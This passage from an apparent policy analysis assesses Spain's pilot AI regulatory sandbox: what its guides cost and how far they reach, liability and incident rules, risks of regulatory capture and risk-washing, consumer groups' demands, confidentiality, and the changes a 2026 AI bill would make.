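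The ministry has responded to the shortage of places by saying that the guides are for everyone. In April 2025 it promised them to all AI developers in Spain, and when the sandbox closed it presented them as a practical reference until the standards are approved. This response makes sense in principle, because sandboxes directly help only the firms inside them. Ahern, drawing on World Bank research into financial sandboxes, describes them as resource-intensive and as "helping the chosen few, not the many". Advice centres that answer questions from any company can reach far more small firms, and free guides let a sandbox offer some of the same help.

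The €4.3 million budget comes to about €390,000 for each of the eleven systems that finished, so it matters how many firms the guides reach. Even if much of the money went on the guides and administration, €390,000 is very large compared with the cost of compliance for an average system, which the CNMC, quoting the Commission's 2021 proposal, put at €6,000 to €7,000. The CNMC warned that this cost could be much higher in particular cases.

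Suppose the guides saved each company €3,000, a little under half of that estimate. About 1,400 companies would have to use them for the savings to match the budget. Fewer would be enough if compliance costs more than the Commission thought, as many companies would probably say, or if what officials learned is worth much of the budget.

The ministry has not released enough information to make this calculation properly. Neither version of the closing announcement gives the number of downloads, the size of the companies using the guides or any example of a firm outside the pilot that changed its product because of them. Download figures would be easy to publish, but they would include law firms, students and people who were just curious. A short survey would be more informative if it asked small companies whether the guides had replaced advice they would otherwise have paid for.

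## Did it make safety oversight stronger or weaker?

The pilot did not loosen any law, and Spanish officials probably learned something from it about how companies build and document high-risk AI. Its weak point was limited outside scrutiny. The same secretariat chose the companies, coached them and judged their work, and the decree kept confidential most of what the secretariat learned about individual systems.

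### No exemptions

Many critics of sandboxes assume that participating firms face more lenient rules. *Sandboxes para la IA en países de América Latina y Europa* (Camacho Gutiérrez, 2025), the Derechos Digitales review, lists looser regulation among the elements academic writers consider essential to a sandbox.

BOE's *Real Decreto 817/2023, de 8 de noviembre* (2023) left the powers of every public authority unchanged. It also kept the conformity assessments required by sector law separate from the Spanish pilot's self-assessment.

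Each applicant signed a declaration that it complied with data protection law, and SEDIA could ask for evidence such as a risk analysis, an impact assessment or the procedure for handling data breaches. Breaking these rules ended the tests permanently. For the sandboxes it requires, the AI Act has what Ahern calls a very limited exception for processing personal data in certain public-interest systems, but the decree had none. The decree's preamble lists a report from the data protection agency, the AEPD, among those the government obtained, but does not summarise the agency's advice or link any provision to it.

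Participants were liable for harm their systems caused during the pilot if the harm resulted from a breach of the rules or from fault. They had to report serious incidents as soon as they knew of them and show what they had done to reduce the risk. SEDIA then had to pass the report to the sector's regulator, if there was one. It could also remove a participant for breaking the law, withholding information, a serious incident or malfunction, or a risk not foreseen in the application.

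Camacho Gutiérrez cites the legal scholars Buocz, Pfotenhauer and Eisenberger, who say that sandboxes often give participants immunity from the regulator and warn against leaving injured third parties unprotected. The Spanish pilot gave participants no immunity from the regulator or from claims by injured third parties. The same scholars also worry that firms may try products on people who have not given informed consent. That concern still applies to the pilot, because its decree had no consent rule of its own and relied on data protection and sector-specific law.

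The safeguards had other gaps:

- Removal ended a company's participation but did not take its product off the market. A system already on sale could stay in use unless another authority stepped in.
- SEDIA had to hear the participant first and then had up to 15 working days to decide. The decree gave it no express power to suspend a system in the meantime, although general administrative law may have provided one.
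- The decree defined an incident as a failure to follow certain procedures "without harmful consequences". Read literally, that makes the reporting duty least clear when someone has been hurt. Officials presumably would not have read it that way, but it is poor drafting for a safety rule.

### What officials and companies could gain

The best argument for the pilot is that it could teach officials how AI systems work, which should make them better able to question what companies tell them. Regulators often lack this knowledge, and Ponce Solé calls technical dependence the Achilles heel of the modern regulatory state. Expertise in fields such as AI has moved to private companies, and public bodies struggle to recruit and keep specialists because they pay less. Regulators therefore rely on information from the firms they oversee, which makes it easier for those firms to win them over.

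The pilot allowed for frequent contact between officials and participants. The decree provided for monthly meetings, and SEDIA was to collect information on how each participant had changed its system and assessed the result. It could demand specific tests to check a company's conclusions and invite other supervisors as observers, who could warn if a participant seemed likely to break the law or product safety rules. An official who has reviewed the documentation for one facial-recognition system should find it easier to notice what is missing from the next.

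It is unclear how much of this knowledge will last. SEDIA ran the pilot, but AESIA is the agency that needs the skills. AESIA should have gained some of them directly by taking part in the simulated assessments. But if the officials involved leave for better-paid jobs, they will take much of the knowledge with them.

The other possible gain is earlier protection for the public. Eleven systems went through the Act's requirements before the high-risk duties applied, and the EU's postponement of those duties has lengthened that head start. If the work was done well, people affected by these systems may already benefit from better records, human oversight and checks for bias. Ahern notes that testing in a sandbox can reveal bias in data or models in time for the provider to correct it. But the companies volunteered, and firms that volunteer for compliance work may well be more careful than average,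 so some would probably have made the same changes anyway.

Experience with sandboxes elsewhere is inconclusive. Ahern reports a shortage of empirical research on whether sandboxes work. Some evidence links financial sandboxes to more venture investment, but investment is a poor measure of safety.

### Regulatory capture

Ponce Solé also presents the opposing argument that officials who work closely with companies for a long time may become complacent, inspect less thoroughly and hesitate to impose penalties, until they serve the industry more than the public. Camacho Gutiérrez cites a 2020 paper for a European Parliament committee that raised the same concern about financial sandboxes.

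Camacho Gutiérrez and Ponce Solé both describe a risk of sandboxes in general. Camacho Gutiérrez stopped collecting data in December 2023, more than a year before the Spanish tests began, and Ponce Solé does not accuse anyone in the AI pilot of favouring participants.

Still, the way the government organised the pilot gave officials some reason to be lenient. SEDIA was promoting Spain as a leader in responsible AI while deciding whether individual companies had done enough. Ponce Solé observes that governments like to present sandboxes as proof of how advanced they are, and a string of failures would have weakened that claim. If a participant's documents fell short, the decree gave it three months to correct them before SEDIA ended its participation, which is sensible in a training programme. Eleven of the twelve participants completed the pilot, but that could reflect good support, lenient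 assessment or both.

Influence could also come through the expert advisers. They were unpaid, and some could come from business. The decree described them as independent and barred them from taking part as providers or users, but it set no wider rules on conflicts of interest, such as a duty to declare paid work for a participant. Ponce Solé considers it crucial to avoid such conflicts.

He adds, citing other scholars, that focusing on small and medium-sized companies can lower the risk of capture. This probably applies to most of the pilot's participants, though not to Airbus or Adevinta. Small companies usually have less political influence, but they may still know far more than the officials they work with, especially in a specialised field such as recognising faces in crowds. The pilot's short duration probably helped at least as much, since participants worked with SEDIA for only about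 fourteen months.

### Official approval as advertising

A sandbox can also mislead customers. Camacho Gutiérrez cites M. Nikolova, who warns that consumers may think the regulator is backing a product when it is only supervising a test. Ahern reports a similar concern about "risk-washing", in which taking part in a financial sandbox makes a product look safer or more compliant than it is.

This objection fits the Spanish pilot better than the other objections do. The secretary of state handed out diplomas at a public ceremony, and Veridas already uses its selection in its publicity. The decree did not restrict how companies could advertise their participation. A shop owner choosing an age-verification system could easily mistake a diploma for official approval.

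Ponce Solé treats the same effect as a benefit, because proof of having passed a sandbox's tests can help a company find funding. That is fair if the tests were demanding, but an investor cannot tell from the diploma whether they were. SEDIA could have reduced the problem cheaply by printing on each diploma that it was not a conformity assessment, and by requiring companies to say so in their advertising.

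### Competition to be the easiest sandbox

Companies that can choose among several sandboxes may pick the least demanding. Ponce Solé worries about this race to the bottom within Spain. Ahern worries about it between EU countries, where national authorities may interpret the Act differently and companies may seek out the interpretation that suits them.

The pilot gave little cause for concern that companies would seek out lenient oversight, because it had no exemptions to offer, it was the first of its kind in the EU, and applicants needed a base in Spain or a partner there. The risk is greater with later sandboxes. Ponce Solé points to rules on AI or sandboxes in Galicia, Asturias and Extremadura, and to city sandboxes in places such as Valencia, Zaragoza and Madrid. None of these authorities can waive the AI Act, but they could be more or less strict about a vague requirement, such as how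 much human oversight is enough. He recommends common national rules, with networks through which sandboxes share results and recognise each other's work. Ahern wants the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, to coordinate the national sandboxes.

### What CECU asked for

CECU, the consumer federation, wanted people outside government and industry to have a say in the pilot, and people harmed by it to have stronger rights. Apart from its objection to testing systems that the EU might ban, these were its main points about oversight in May 2023:

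| CECU's position on the draft | Final decree |
|---|---|
| Civil society and affected groups should sit on the monitoring committee | There is no monitoring committee |
| The expert group should include representatives of consumers and vulnerable groups | No places are reserved for them |
| Companies should have to disprove fault, or be liable without it | Companies are liable only for a breach or fault |
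| The rules should state what happens after a serious incident | Companies must report it and show how they reduced the risk; SEDIA may remove them |
| Self-assessment is the wrong approach | Self-assessment stays, and SEDIA checks the documents |
| People should be able to get an explanation, contest a decision and ask for a human to intervene | These rights are not included |

The worst outcome for CECU was on the committee. The draft had provided for a committee of public authorities, and CECU asked for it to be opened to others. The final decree dropped the committee and instead allowed authorities to collaborate with SEDIA.

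CECU got a little more of what it wanted on the experts. It had complained that they would have no part in preparing the guides, and the final decree let them help improve the guides. At least one expert also had to combine knowledge of AI with another field, such as ethics, law, gender or data protection. But an ethics specialist does not represent job applicants or patients, and the experts had no formal role in choosing the participants.

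The dispute over liability is about who has to prove what. CECU argued that AI systems are so complex and opaque that an injured person would struggle to show what had gone wrong. If an automated call failed to pick up a patient's worsening symptoms, the patient would have to prove under the decree that the provider had broken a rule or been careless, and much of the evidence would be in confidential technical documents. Reversing the burden of proof would require the provider to show that it was not at fault. Under strict liability, the patient would need to prove only the harm and its cause.

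The government had a practical reason to resist tougher liability, which could have put off companies that were taking part without payment. But the decree left more of the risk with patients and job applicants, who had not agreed to take part.

CECU had asked whether a company would have to suspend a system that caused serious problems. The final decree let SEDIA remove the company from the sandbox but did not require the company to suspend the system. CECU also asked what would happen to a system if its provider withdrew. The decree required the provider to keep confidential information secret and ruled out compensation, but it did not cover the system itself. That question now has practical relevance because one of the twelve systems was missing from the closing ceremony.

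The objection to self-assessment applies more to the AI Act than to the pilot. The Act lets many providers of high-risk systems assess themselves, and a pilot meant to test the Act could hardly omit that. But SEDIA had the power to demand tests, and it could have had an independent laboratory examine two or three systems. Comparing the laboratory's results with the companies' own would have shown how far self-assessment can be trusted, which would be useful well beyond Spain.

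### What the public can find out

The decree promised confidentiality for trade secrets and for all the data and information that companies supplied for their self-assessments, which would include any evidence of bias or poor accuracy. SEDIA could use this material in guides and reports if it was fully anonymized, and could share reports on results with other authorities. It needed a company's agreement to use that company's practices as an example.

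Some secrecy was necessary, since few companies would reveal their weaknesses if competitors could read about them. Anonymity is also difficult with no more than two systems in each area, because any detailed account of a telephone assistant for patients would identify Tucuvi. But SEDIA could report, without identifying anyone, how many systems showed bias, how many failed the first review of their documents and which requirements caused the most trouble.

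The closing announcement by Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation includes no such figures or test results and describes no failures. The only documents it links to are the guides. The decree required only a general report on the pilot and did not oblige SEDIA to publish the evaluation reports it gave to participants.

Other sandboxes are more open. According to Ponce Solé, the authorities in Spain's financial sandbox publish a document with their conclusions at the end of the process. Camacho Gutiérrez reports that Norway's data protection authority offers selected AI projects guidance in return for complete openness about the assessments. That much openness might have deterred some Spanish applicants, but SEDIA had nearly four applications for every place and could have done without a few.

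In 2023, CECU asked for stronger transparency rules because it considered the draft's reference to Spain's general transparency law inadequate. The final article on confidentiality leaves out even that reference. The law still applies to sandboxes, with its usual exceptions, so journalists and researchers can at least request documents.

Even published information can be hard to find. If a professor of administrative law like Ponce Solé can miss the final selection of participants, most people affected by the systems have little chance of finding it. He recommends that each public administration put its calls, decisions and reports on sandboxes in one place, which would cost very little.

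### What the 2026 AI bill would change

Congress has been considering the government's AI bill since June 2026, according to Ponce Solé. Article 11 of the bill deals with sandboxes. The bill needs an absolute majority in Congress because it is for an organic law, a category that includes laws on fundamental rights.

The most important change for oversight is that the bill would make the involvement of other authorities mandatory. Under the decree, SEDIA could invite them to observe but did not have to. Under the bill, as Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation summarises it, every AI sandbox must include the authorities that make policy for the sectors it covers and the relevant fundamental-rights authorities. In a sandbox for recruitment software, for instance, an equality body could ask whether a ranking system disadvantages women or older applicants. How much this helps will depend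 on whether such bodies can see the test results and insist on changes. The ministry's summary doesn't cover either point, and it doesn't mention places for consumer groups or other civil-society organisations.

The bill would allow only market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, and notifying authorities, which oversee the bodies that carry out conformity assessments, to set up additional sandboxes. This should help the officials who supervise companies learn from the sandboxes. But officials who advise a company may later have to inspect or penalise it, which makes regulatory capture a more serious concern than it was when SEDIA was in charge.

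Companies will also have more to gain from these sandboxes than from the pilot. They will get the AI Act's protection against fines, and Ahern notes that the Act calls on supervisors to use their legal discretion to support innovation. If the new sandboxes are as confidential as the pilot was, the public will have to take more on trust than it did then.
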